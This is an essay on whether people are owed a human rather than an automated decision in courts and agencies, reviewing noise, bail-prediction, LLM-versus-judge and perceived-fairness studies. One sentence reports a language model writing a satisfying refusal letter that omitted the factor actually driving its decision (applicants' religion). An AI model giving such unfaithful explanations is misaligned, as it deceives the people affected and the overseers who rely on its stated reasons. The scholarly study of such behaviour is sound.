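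Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in some other way. Role reversibility could therefore be necessary for human judges but not for machines. For example, a judge who is exempt from a curfew may enforce it more harshly than he would if he had to obey it. Subjecting a program to the curfew would not restrain it, because it has no interest in going out at night, but a legislature could secure restraint by limiting the penalties.

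This works well when the goal is restraint or impartiality, but less well when the goal is equal standing itself. Suppose a town lets its best-informed family decide every dispute, and the family decides wisely and never takes advantage. The other residents get good decisions, but they are still the family's subjects. If equality is valuable partly because nobody has that kind of power over others, better decisions cannot make up for its loss. It is less clear whether a program could have such power. A calculator does not dominate anyone, but an artificial judge that nobody could overrule, or a company that controlled one, might.

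### Humans or persons?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it also has robot defendants. So they value a shared position under the law, and being human matters only because, so far, only humans clearly hold that position.

Legal personhood alone would not enable an artificial judge to stand in a defendant's place. Companies count as persons for many legal purposes, including owning property and being fined, but nobody proposes that they serve on juries. An artificial defendant would need something to lose. It would also have to remain the same individual between the offence and the punishment, which is hard to guarantee for software. If its owner could pause it for the length of a prison sentence, or restore a copy from the day before the trial, the sentence would mean little. Copying matters for judging as well. Twelve copies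 of one system would not be twelve separate jurors, and a single system used in every court would judge everyone but rarely be tried itself.

The Max Planck Institute's *Right to a Human Decision?* describes a German doctoral project that examines two philosophical defences of human judgment. The first draws on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not the same as understanding them. The second draws on the philosopher Axel Honneth, for whom dignity depends on people recognising one another. Neither defence mentions biology as such. Searle's objection would not apply to an artificial judge that did understand, though he thought that running a program could never be enough for understanding. On Honneth's view, an artificial judge and the person judged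 would have to recognise each other, which depends partly on how the rest of us come to treat such judges.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the argument from role reversibility but still denies that an AI judge could ever be adequate. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle, and a monster who knows every statistical pattern in written text. Each can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. Suppose they predict a ruling that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe particles and the monster can only describe patterns of words, so neither gives him a reason why he *ought* to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that all AI systems share this defect, however good their rulings.

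The Martian and the monster lack reasons because the thought experiment gives them only predictions, but a real system might have more. A physicist could in principle describe a human judge's brain entirely in terms of particles, and that would not show that the judge never decided anything for a reason. Similarly, whether a language model can respond to reasons remains open even though it works by statistics. A claim about every possible AI needs more support than a thought experiment that assumes the answer.

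In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect role reversibility with mercy, which they say nobody could automate even in principle. This seems to conflict with their earlier paper, in which they welcomed robot judges. If an artificial being could stand trial and hope for leniency, it is hard to see why it could not show leniency to others. The two papers are consistent if "automate" means handing mercy to a tool, because an artificial person would no longer be a tool.

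Some people would still want a human judge. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview, Tasioulas says that reciprocity and solidarity are possible when one human judges another. Reciprocity seems open to any being that can give and respond to reasons. Solidarity may require more, such as shared experience. A judge who has been ill, buried a parent and worried about money knows from experience some of what a defendant is talking about. An artificial person might not, but neither would a human judge who had led a very sheltered life. Shared experience is therefore a good reason to want judges from many backgrounds, but a weaker reason to require permanently that judges be human.

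For now, a right to be judged by a person and a right to be judged by a human would in practice both require a human official, because no existing AI system can stand trial, lose its liberty or vote.

### Judging as self-government

Tasioulas compares trial by jury with democracy. People value governing themselves even if a benevolent dictator would make better decisions, and in the same way they may value trial by their peers even if experts would reach better verdicts.

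The same question arises in politics, where using AI to help people govern themselves is different from letting it govern them. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) suggests that AI could help a group discover what its members want and where they might agree, but warns against letting it make binding decisions or using it to justify political outcomes after the fact.

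But citizens might vote for automated decisions, for example through a legislature that lets software decide benefit claims. Majority rule has its own claim to respect, as Mashaw recognised. Citizens can govern themselves without doing everything themselves, but they must be able to find out what the software does in their name and take the power back. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises a paper in which the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must widely be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. If citizens voted for a system that nobody could examine, they would give up some of their self-government.

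Jury service lets ordinary citizens help apply the law, as well as help make it by voting. A right to be judged by a person does not protect this role if the right belongs only to the defendant. A defendant might sensibly prefer an accurate program to twelve strangers, but if every defendant chose the program, citizens would stop serving on juries, and no defendant has the authority to give up that role on their behalf.

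## Are people owed the most accurate decision instead of a human one?

A defendant has good reason to choose an accurate program over a jury of twelve strangers. If the jury wrongly convicts him, he goes to prison, and it is little comfort that his fellow citizens were governing themselves. An asylum seeker whom an official wrongly rejects is in a similar position. If software would make fewer of these mistakes, a right to a human decision requires some people to suffer serious and avoidable wrongs so that a person makes the decision. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how bad human decisions are and how much better software would be.

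### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish bias in professional judgment from noise, which they define as unwanted variability in judgments. A bathroom scale that always adds two kilos is biased, while one that shows a different weight each time you step on it is noisy. Tasioulas summarises the three forms of noise they describe. Level noise is a difference in averages, as when one judge is more severe than her colleagues. Pattern noise is a difference in which cases judges treat more severely, so two judges with the same average sentence may be hard on different kinds of offender. Occasion noise occurs when a judge would decide the same case differently on another day.

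Those who put accuracy first cite *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of the American asylum system. It found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88 per cent. The court assigned cases at random, so the gap cannot be explained by one judge having weaker cases.

Suppose each judge hears 100 similar applicants, 40 of whom meet the legal test for asylum. The strict judge admits 5, so she wrongly refuses at least 35. The lenient judge admits 88, so he wrongly admits at least 48. Together they make at least 83 mistakes in 200 cases. The minimum is still 83 if 20 or 70 of each hundred qualify, so an outsider doesn't need to know who qualifies to tell that these judges are often wrong.

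Occasion noise is harder to prove. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites two well-known attempts. In one, parole boards granted fewer requests as a session went on, then more after a meal break. Critics replied that the cases did not come up in random order and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. In the other, Eren and Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

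Sunstein argues that an algorithm has no noise because it gives an applicant the same answer on Monday as on Wednesday. This is true of fixed rules and most trained predictors, but language models usually involve some chance. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* objected to using them to interpret legal texts because of the random and arbitrary choices in their design. Sunstein also accepts that a noiseless algorithm can be wrong every time. Applicants would then lose the chance they have in Miami of drawing a lenient judge instead of a strict one.

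Tasioulas objects that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein are too quick to treat discretion as noisy. A judge's departure from a rule is noise only if there was no good reason for it, or if judges don't reliably follow such reasons. A judge who shortens a sentence because the defendant's child is dying is responding to a fact, and other good judges might well do the same. The law may also allow a range of sentences, so one judge can give three years and another four for the same offence without either breaking the law, though it is debatable whether that is fair.

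This is a good correction to the definition, but it doesn't justify the 83-point gap between the two judges in Miami. The good reasons for admitting someone come from her case, and random assignment gave both judges roughly the same mix of cases, so most of the gap must come from the judges.

### The New York bail study

Noise shows that people are inconsistent, but not that software would do better. The best-known attempt to show that it would is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which used records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges setting bail to consider only the risk that a defendant would not come back to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

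The records show outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, so the researchers could not tell whether a jailed defendant would have come back. To get around this, they compared lenient judges with strict ones, who had similar defendants because the courts assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and have the model choose the 10 riskiest for jail. The model and the strict judge have now each released 80 of 100 similar defendants, so the researchers can compare how many of each 80 missed court.

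In a citywide simulation, using the model reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent with no increase in jailing, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in missed dates. The judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

The study's limits are well known. It simulated the model's decisions on old cases, and no court put them into effect. The larger estimates also depend on assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody could observe. Judges may have had aims that were left out of the model, such as protecting a frightened victim or keeping a mother with her children, in which case some of their apparent mistakes were not mistakes. And predicting that someone will miss court doesn't show that jail is the right response, since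 a reminder might have been enough.

Huq cites this study and another on domestic violence, which found that machine-led decisions at the first court appearance could have cut the rate of repeat offending from 20 per cent to 10 among those released. He notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict whether an individual will be violent. Still, the bail study made it hard to assume that an experienced judge predicts better than a formula.

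### Language models and judges on the same cases

Bail involves a prediction that can be checked against what happens later. Most legal questions involve no such prediction, so researchers who compare language models with judges on those questions have to choose what counts as a correct answer.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that others had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like a judge, but none worked.

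Posner and Saran next tested language models on a car accident case from *Law Matters*. In that paper, Klerman and Spamann (2024) had asked 61 federal judges to decide the realistic but fictitious case, varying the state where the court sat, the state where the accident happened and which party deserved sympathy. They found only weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech magazine article, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified which state's law applied every time, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 per cent, but GPT-4.1, released only a few months before GPT-5, scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two states.

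The judges' 52 per cent is less damning than it sounds, because a loose legal standard gives judges some freedom, and they may have used it to avoid a result that seemed unjust. Posner and Saran therefore describe the judges' apparent weakness as a strength. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether his audience would want law students as judges. But the judges also made some plain factual and legal errors.

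*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude models with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' own and were closer to the judges' average. The study treats that average as a minimal benchmark for accuracy because nobody knows the correct sentence. But by this measure, a program that always returned the average would get a perfect score, and a judge who gave a different sentence because she noticed something important that her colleagues had missed would count as inaccurate.

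In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decide cases where law and justice conflict with how laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, decide them. Their six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions. People balanced law and justice, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would do, but still far more rigid than people. So a model may spot a hardship in a letter without giving it the weight a judge would.

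An advocate's skill can also influence the decisions of a model acting as judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so each advocate would win half the time if skill made no difference. The stronger advocates won 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge, and the strongest won 63 to just over 90 per cent of the time against the weakest.

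A good judge should respond to good arguments, so some persuadability is healthy. But at 90 per cent, the result depends more on who can afford the better advocate than on the case. A low figure isn't always reassuring either. One of the smallest models had the lowest figure, and Suttle and Lillis warn that a model may seem hard to persuade because it can't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. They did not test human judges, who may be just as easy to sway.

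Other errors may be common to many models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about whether someone had acted reasonably. The models' answers were generally similar to the participants' but less varied, and they tended to favour the government and companies. That tendency matters to someone challenging a government agency.

Older models sometimes failed badly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several of them took the qualifying exam for the Polish National Appeal Chamber. One judge remarked that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." The models averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but less than 40 per cent for legal reasoning.

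Models have improved so quickly that such scores are soon out of date. The case for letting a model decide is already strong when a question has a definite legal answer. The experiments show that models and judges decide differently when law and justice conflict, but they don't show which of them decides better.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq considers four justifications for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the interests of the person judged, defects in how machines decide, and wider effects on society. On accuracy, he notes that the US Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a true verdict, even in death penalty cases. The Court asks instead whether a procedure keeps the overall risk of error acceptably low, and machines will often do better by that standard. He replies to the second and third justifications that the law often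 lets people take part only in limited ways, and that software can also use evidence about individuals.

Requiring human decisions may have several wider effects. Human decisions cost money, so the requirement may discourage a state from using coercion too freely. It may also protect against officials who trust machines too much, keep power from concentrating in the hands of whoever owns the data, and leave the law room to develop. Huq takes these worries seriously but doubts that individual rights are a good response. People assert their rights erratically, and many cannot stand up to a government or a large company. He prefers direct measures such as regular audits and breaking up concentrations of power.

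He ends by tentatively suggesting a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. This right would require, at a minimum, a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and that meets the usual industry standards. The tool should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work.

In statistics, calibration means only that predicted rates match actual rates. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 defendants a 20 per cent risk of reoffending, and 20 of them reoffend. The tool is perfectly calibrated for this group, but its score doesn't show which 20 will reoffend. Jailing all 100 would mean jailing 80 people needlessly, while releasing them all would free 20 who will reoffend. If a fifth of all defendants reoffend, a tool that gives everyone a score of 20 per cent is also perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for distinguishing one defendant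 from another.

Calibration also allows unequal treatment. A court might jail defendants scored at 40 per cent and release those scored at 10 per cent, using scores that are well calibrated in both parts of the city.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Scored at 40% and jailed | 500 | 200 |
| Scored at 10% and released | 500 | 800 |
| Would reoffend if released | 250 | 160 |
| Would not reoffend | 750 | 840 |
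| Jailed needlessly | 300 | 120 |
| Share of harmless defendants jailed | 40% | 14% |

A harmless defendant from the North is almost three times as likely to go to jail as one from the South. The court could remove this gap only by treating people with the same score differently or by using a different tool. Huq acknowledges that bail tools can't equalise all the common measures of false positives at once. He calls this a problem of equity, not accuracy, and notes that human judges would have the same problem and make more mistakes overall.

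It is also odd to call good calibration an individual right. Someone who is refused can't tell from that one decision whether the tool is well calibrated. If the tool is well calibrated and meets Huq's other conditions, she may have no claim even though its decision about her was wrong. Huq's own doubts about using individual rights to fix systemic problems seem to apply here, and regular audits would probably do more than lawsuits.

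### A right to a better decision

The law professor Cary Coglianese, who reviewed Huq's article for The Regulatory Review, reads it as an argument for a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. He wants governments to ask whether human judgment does better than digital algorithms, and to test and audit the algorithms thoroughly. He also doubts that people will always prefer a human, and thinks they may eventually demand a right to be judged by a machine. eBay has a fully automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, and customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Some applicants, meanwhile, now wait years for an official's decision.

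If a machine really is better in every relevant respect, it is hard to disagree with him. But if "better" includes being heard by someone who can answer for the decision, a more accurate machine may still be worse overall. Defining "better" as only accuracy, cost and speed assumes that the process has no value of its own. The eBay example also differs from a fraud accusation, since customers who dislike eBay's tool can shop elsewhere.

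In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi reject the argument's premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from humans and are often biased too, so it is a mistake to imagine a machine as a human judge with the bias removed. In their view, decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. They also argue that some of the human traits that cause serious problems have great virtues.

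The experiments give this some support. Judges who are open to sympathy can be moved by irrelevant things, but Katz and Zamir's participants also noticed when a rule would produce an injustice. It may be hard to have one without the other. But showing that machines decide differently does not show that they decide worse. Solove and Matsumi are most convincing when they criticize haste. Their claim that algorithms might never handle moral considerations is much less certain, given how fast the technology is changing.

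### How large would the gain have to be?

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a year. Its officials get 12 per cent wrong, and software would get 8 per cent wrong. Switching to software would prevent 400 mistakes, and 10,000 people would lose a human decision, or 25 for each mistake prevented. The agency should switch if a mistake is more than 25 times as bad for someone as not having a person decide. More generally, it should switch if

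*g* > *v* / *h*,

where *g* is the fall in the error rate, *v* is what a human decision is worth to each person, and *h* is the harm of a mistake. If a human decision is worth a fiftieth of the harm of a mistake, software has to reduce the error rate by more than 2 percentage points.

The arithmetic is easy once *v* is known, but there is no settled way to find *v*. Volokh judges only by results, so for him it is zero. Anyone who thinks an automated decision violates dignity in the German constitutional sense would say that no gain in accuracy could justify it. Tasioulas takes a position between these two but doesn't say how large a gain in accuracy would justify giving up a human decision.

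Surveys might not tell us much about how highly people value human decisions. Huq cites research in which people valued privacy differently depending on whether they were asked to sell it or pay for it, and these surveys could easily have the same problem. People's behavior is also hard to interpret. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a very effective program for finding defective water pipes, although the human choices that replaced it had a far lower success rate. Residents may have valued human judgment enough to accept worse results, or they may not have trusted the city.

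Higher stakes raise both *v* and *h*, so they don't settle the matter either. If an agency accuses a mother of hurting her child, she has a lot to lose from a mistake and an equally strong reason to want a person to hear her.

The formula also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The software's 800 mistakes might include 300 people whose claims the officials would have decided correctly. The switch would then help 700 people and harm 300, and the 300 may reasonably ask why they should be made worse off to help the others. Letting people choose between an official and the software would avoid some of this. Choice works best when a mistake would mostly harm the person being judged, as with an application for benefits. A defendant seeking bail might choose a lenient judge over an accurate program, and could harm someone else if wrongly released.

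Accuracy is hardest to measure where human judgment seems most valuable. Researchers can count missed court dates, but they have no agreed answers for appeals that divide experienced judges. Nobody can show that *g* is large in such cases, so even a modest value for human judgment may justify keeping a judge. Posner takes a similar view of close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

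## Do people feel less respected when a machine decides?

It is hard to measure how much people value being judged by a human, so researchers have measured how fair decisions seem instead. They describe a decision, tell some participants that a human made it and others that software did, and compare the two groups' ratings. These experiments are better evidence about perceived fairness than about respect, and most participants were rating a stranger's case with nothing at stake for themselves.

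### The first experiments

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a small British city. Each participant read and reacted aloud to 15 invented cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan or a promotion or frozen their bank account. Many found these decisions undignified or weird. One complained that "there's no sense of negotiation". Others accepted a refusal more readily if the applicant could have done something about it, such as asking to borrow less.

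The researchers then tested four ways of explaining such decisions on 325 people online and another 65 who saw all four. The style of explanation mattered only to people who could compare several. None of the cases had a human decision-maker, so the study can't show whether people would have objected less to a bank clerk who used the same percentages. Binns and colleagues also dropped most of their questions about dignity and respect, partly because people in early tests found them too human to apply to a computer.

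*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) added a comparison with human decision-makers. In September 2020, the researchers gave 1,710 Americans a story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and always lost. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

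Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and an understandable decision raised them by 0.31. The gap between the human and the algorithm was about the same for the camera as for the prison sentence, which is surprising if people mainly want a human to decide grave moral questions.

A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points. The average ratings were as follows:

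| | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Decision hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Decision easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

People rated an algorithm that held a hearing lower than a judge who didn't. But they rated an algorithm that held a hearing and also gave an understandable decision about the same as a judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter a great deal to a court that now decides without hearings and explains little, but it compares a good machine procedure with a poor human one. When both followed the same procedure, people still preferred the judge.

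To work out why, the researchers also estimated how much of the gap would disappear among people who held the same beliefs about the judge. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak for only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check. If the estimates are roughly right, most people who call a machine judge unfair suspect that it does the job badly, and better machines might change their minds. But the four beliefs together leave almost a third of the gap unexplained.

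### Reasons and reviewers

Officials often refuse requests by letter, without meeting the person affected. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three such letters. One refused to move an Afghan asylum seeker closer to his sister, one refused a child a daycare place, and one turned down an applicant for a master's degree. The letters either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

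The letters also varied in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some mentioned only "the applicable regulations", and some stated the general rule. With each of these, people rated the human decision more than 0.47 points fairer than the automated one on a seven-point scale. The most informative letters applied the rule to the case. For example, they told the mother that the daycare centres she had chosen were full, or that she might have got a place further away. With these letters, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points, and for the asylum seeker and the student it was no longer statistically significant.

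So a good explanation seems to give people much of what they want from an official. Worryingly, the empty reference to regulations also raised ratings compared with giving no reason, by 0.39 points for officials and 0.30 for machines. People also had no way to tell whether the detailed reasons were the real ones. A language model could write an equally satisfying letter that left out the factor that changed its decision, as one did with loan applicants' religion.

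Adding a person to the process also makes it seem fairer, perhaps more than it should. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 people on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some participants read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. This closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions, even when the human barely looked at the case. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable.

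### People who distrust officials

The reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar notice describing an earlier version of the research, reports that the gap between human and machine judges was smaller to begin with among Black participants than among white ones. Perhaps Black participants find a judge's presence less reassuring because they have less reason to trust judges.

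Other American studies have found similar results. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) asked 1,800 people about judges' use of AI for bail and sentencing. Participants generally saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate, but Black participants trusted the AI-assisted decisions more, and thought them fairer, than white or Hispanic participants did. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng in which people overall preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

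Distrust of the courts can't fully explain Black participants' greater trust in AI-assisted decisions. As Fine and colleagues note, Hispanic Americans also trust the courts less than white Americans do, yet Hispanic participants in their experiment did not share that greater trust in AI-assisted decisions.

Afrobarometer's *Popular trust in Kenya's courts declines as barriers to justice persist* reports that half of Kenyans trust the courts, down from 61 per cent in 2011, and that only 3 per cent would take a legal problem to a formal court. Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *The rule of law or the rule of robots*, used a nationally representative survey to test whether Kenyans would accept judges who get their legal research from AI. An earlier draft, *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots*, includes a story in which a man named Martin rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall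 to stop a violent attack, and a court decides whether he broke the rule against riding there. Some of the 2,246 participants read that a legal researcher had guided the court, and others read that "a special computer program" had. They considered the decision no less legitimate when the program had guided the court.

The researchers had language models in mind, but participants may have pictured something much simpler. A court still made the decision in every story, so the study shows that Kenyans accept a machine as a law clerk, but not whether they would accept one as a judge.

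### When people prefer the machine

People sometimes prefer an algorithm to a human, even when the decision affects them. *Ruled by robots* (2024) describes an online experiment in which participants could choose whether a person or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute money among them. More than 60 per cent chose the algorithm, and worry about human bias was not the reason. Yet participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably. It isn't obvious whether people's choices beforehand or their feelings afterwards are the better guide to what they value.

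Henning and Langenbach mention earlier studies in which people preferred automated decisions for traffic control, law enforcement and university admissions. Their own participants rated an automated rejection from a university as less fair unless it came with individual reasons, so findings can differ even for the same kind of decision.

According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, a 2025 review of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, suggests that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the task requires attention to their individual circumstances. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task where people prefer AI. If this is right, most defendants would not prefer a machine to a judge at a bail hearing, even if they thought it was more capable, because they want their own circumstances considered.

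The preference for humans seems to be shrinking in everyday consumer life. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, responses to AI were more negative than responses to humans by a small margin, 0.21 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each side of a typical comparison, the one who dealt with AI would give the lower rating about 56 per cent of the time. The aversion has approached zero in the most recent years, especially in judgments of competence, and it is weaker in more realistic studies.

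Courts may be different. The gaps in Chen and colleagues' two experiments from 2020 and 2021 are roughly a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, and experiments published in 2026 still found a gap. Zehnle and colleagues also found stronger aversion in public safety than in business. But in John's hearing before the algorithm, he talked to a computer that transcribed what he said. A current language model could answer him and ask questions, and people might well think more highly of that kind of hearing.

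### Tyler on being heard

Many of these researchers cite the American psychologist Tom Tyler, who argues in his theory of procedural justice that people care about how an authority treats them as well as about whether they win. People are more likely to see an authority as legitimate if it lets them speak, seems neutral and treats them with respect, and so they are more likely to accept its decisions and obey the law even when they lose. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who felt fairly treated tended to see the authorities as more legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate reported breaking the law less.

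Earlier psychologists had assumed that people want to speak because it helps them get the outcome they want. Tyler and his colleague Allan Lind argued that being heard also tells people that they count as members of the group. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students rated a procedure as fairer if they could give their opinion, even when they gave it after the decision was final. They rated it fairer still if they spoke before the decision.

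If Lind and Tyler are right, a hearing before a machine should be worth less than one before a person, because a machine doesn't belong to the group and can't welcome anyone into it. In both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a hearing raised the human judge's rating more than the algorithm's, by 0.47 points versus 0.13 in the first and 0.36 versus 0.23 in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the direction the theory predicts, so I would not treat the question as closed.

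The evidence that fair treatment makes people obey the law is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. In a 2017 review, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that it is mostly correlational. People who already trust the courts may remember being treated well and also obey the law, even if the treatment didn't cause them to obey. Experiments could settle this, but their results have been mixed. Drivers in Queensland thought better of the police when officers followed a more courteous script at roadside breath tests, but a similar trial in Scotland left drivers less satisfied. Tyler replied that critics were judging the theory too hastily.

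The experiments on John Smith and the German letters measured what people thought of a decision, and nobody in them had to obey one. Researchers often warn that people will disobey courts and agencies that automate their decisions. They may be right, but for now the warning relies on the uncertain assumption that people who rate a decision poorly are more likely to disobey it.

### What a feeling can prove

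People may feel insulted because of a mistaken belief. A woman may resent an automated refusal because she believes that the software ignored her letter, when it took every word into account. Similarly, if people call machine judges unfair because they think the machines are inaccurate, evidence about accuracy can show that they are wrong. It would be odd to keep a less accurate human judge only because people wrongly believe that the human is more accurate.

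People can also fail to notice a real wrong. The students in Lind's experiment liked being consulted after the decision, but a hearing that can't change anything is still a sham. A defendant whose judge glanced at the algorithm's recommendation and signed it has grounds for complaint, even if thousands of survey participants, who didn't face jail themselves, thought the procedure fair.

So we can't infer that people have a right to a human decision-maker because most prefer one, or that nobody is wronged by a machine's decision because most people don't mind. But surveys can test the factual claims people make in arguments about the right. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker will pass, and the consumer research gives him some support. Flanagan and colleagues use their survey in a similar way. Legal theorists often appeal to what ordinary people understand by the rule of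 law, so it is reasonable to ask ordinary people whether that understanding rules out help from a machine.

People's feelings about a decision may be better evidence of whether it respects them than of whether it is accurate, because respect depends partly on convention. Refusing to shake someone's hand, for example, is insulting where people take it as an insult. If nearly everyone in a country feels that an automated accusation of fraud shows contempt, an agency that knows this and sends one anyway is being disrespectful, however capable its software is. But this argument weakens as customs change, so it can't support a permanent right.

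Public acceptance also matters because courts and agencies in a democracy act in the name of citizens, who are entitled to a say in how this is done, even if some citizens have poor reasons for their views. Chen and colleagues sensibly treat the fairness gap as a reason to keep human judges, though not necessarily a decisive one. How much it counts should depend partly on who is dissatisfied. A government that looked only at average ratings could easily miss dissatisfaction among the people courts judge most often.

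## How do constitutions and courts limit automated decisions?

A constitution can settle how the state must treat people, whatever the public or the government later prefers. Few constitutions mention machines. The best-known exception is the constitution of Bremen, a German city-state, which voters approved in 1947. Article 12 of the *Landesverfassung der Freien Hansestadt Bremen* begins "Der Mensch steht höher als Technik und Maschine" (the human being ranks above technology and machines).

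Article 12 of Bremen's constitution is explicitly based on the worth of persons, but it offers little help to someone refused by an automated system because it doesn't specify which decisions a person must make. It allows the legislature to restrict or ban technology to protect human personality, but doesn't require it to. Federal law also overrides Bremen's. In 2023, Bremen's parliament passed an amendment to the state constitution (*Gesetz zur Änderung der Landesverfassung*) that added a duty to protect human dignity as well as respect it, but did not change Article 12.

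Article 5 of the same constitution is less famous but does more to protect human judgment. It requires the police to bring anyone they arrest before a judge by the next day, and the judge must question the prisoner and decide whether to release them. In 1947 "judge" can only have meant a human judge. Most of the protection that courts and legislatures have given to human judgment likewise comes from rules that have some older purpose and happen to require a person.

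### Germany draws a line at discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a decision entirely by machine if another law authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear, and statutes often grant it with the word "may". A margin of assessment is freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met without a court substituting its own view, as examiners do when they grade answers.

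Suppose a statute requires an agency to pay anyone who claims within 30 days of losing a job, but lets it accept a late claim if refusing would be unfair. With the right authorisation, software can check the dates and pay those who claimed on time, but an official has to decide the late claims. The underlying value is legality, which here means that if the legislature gave the agency a choice, somebody at the agency should make it.

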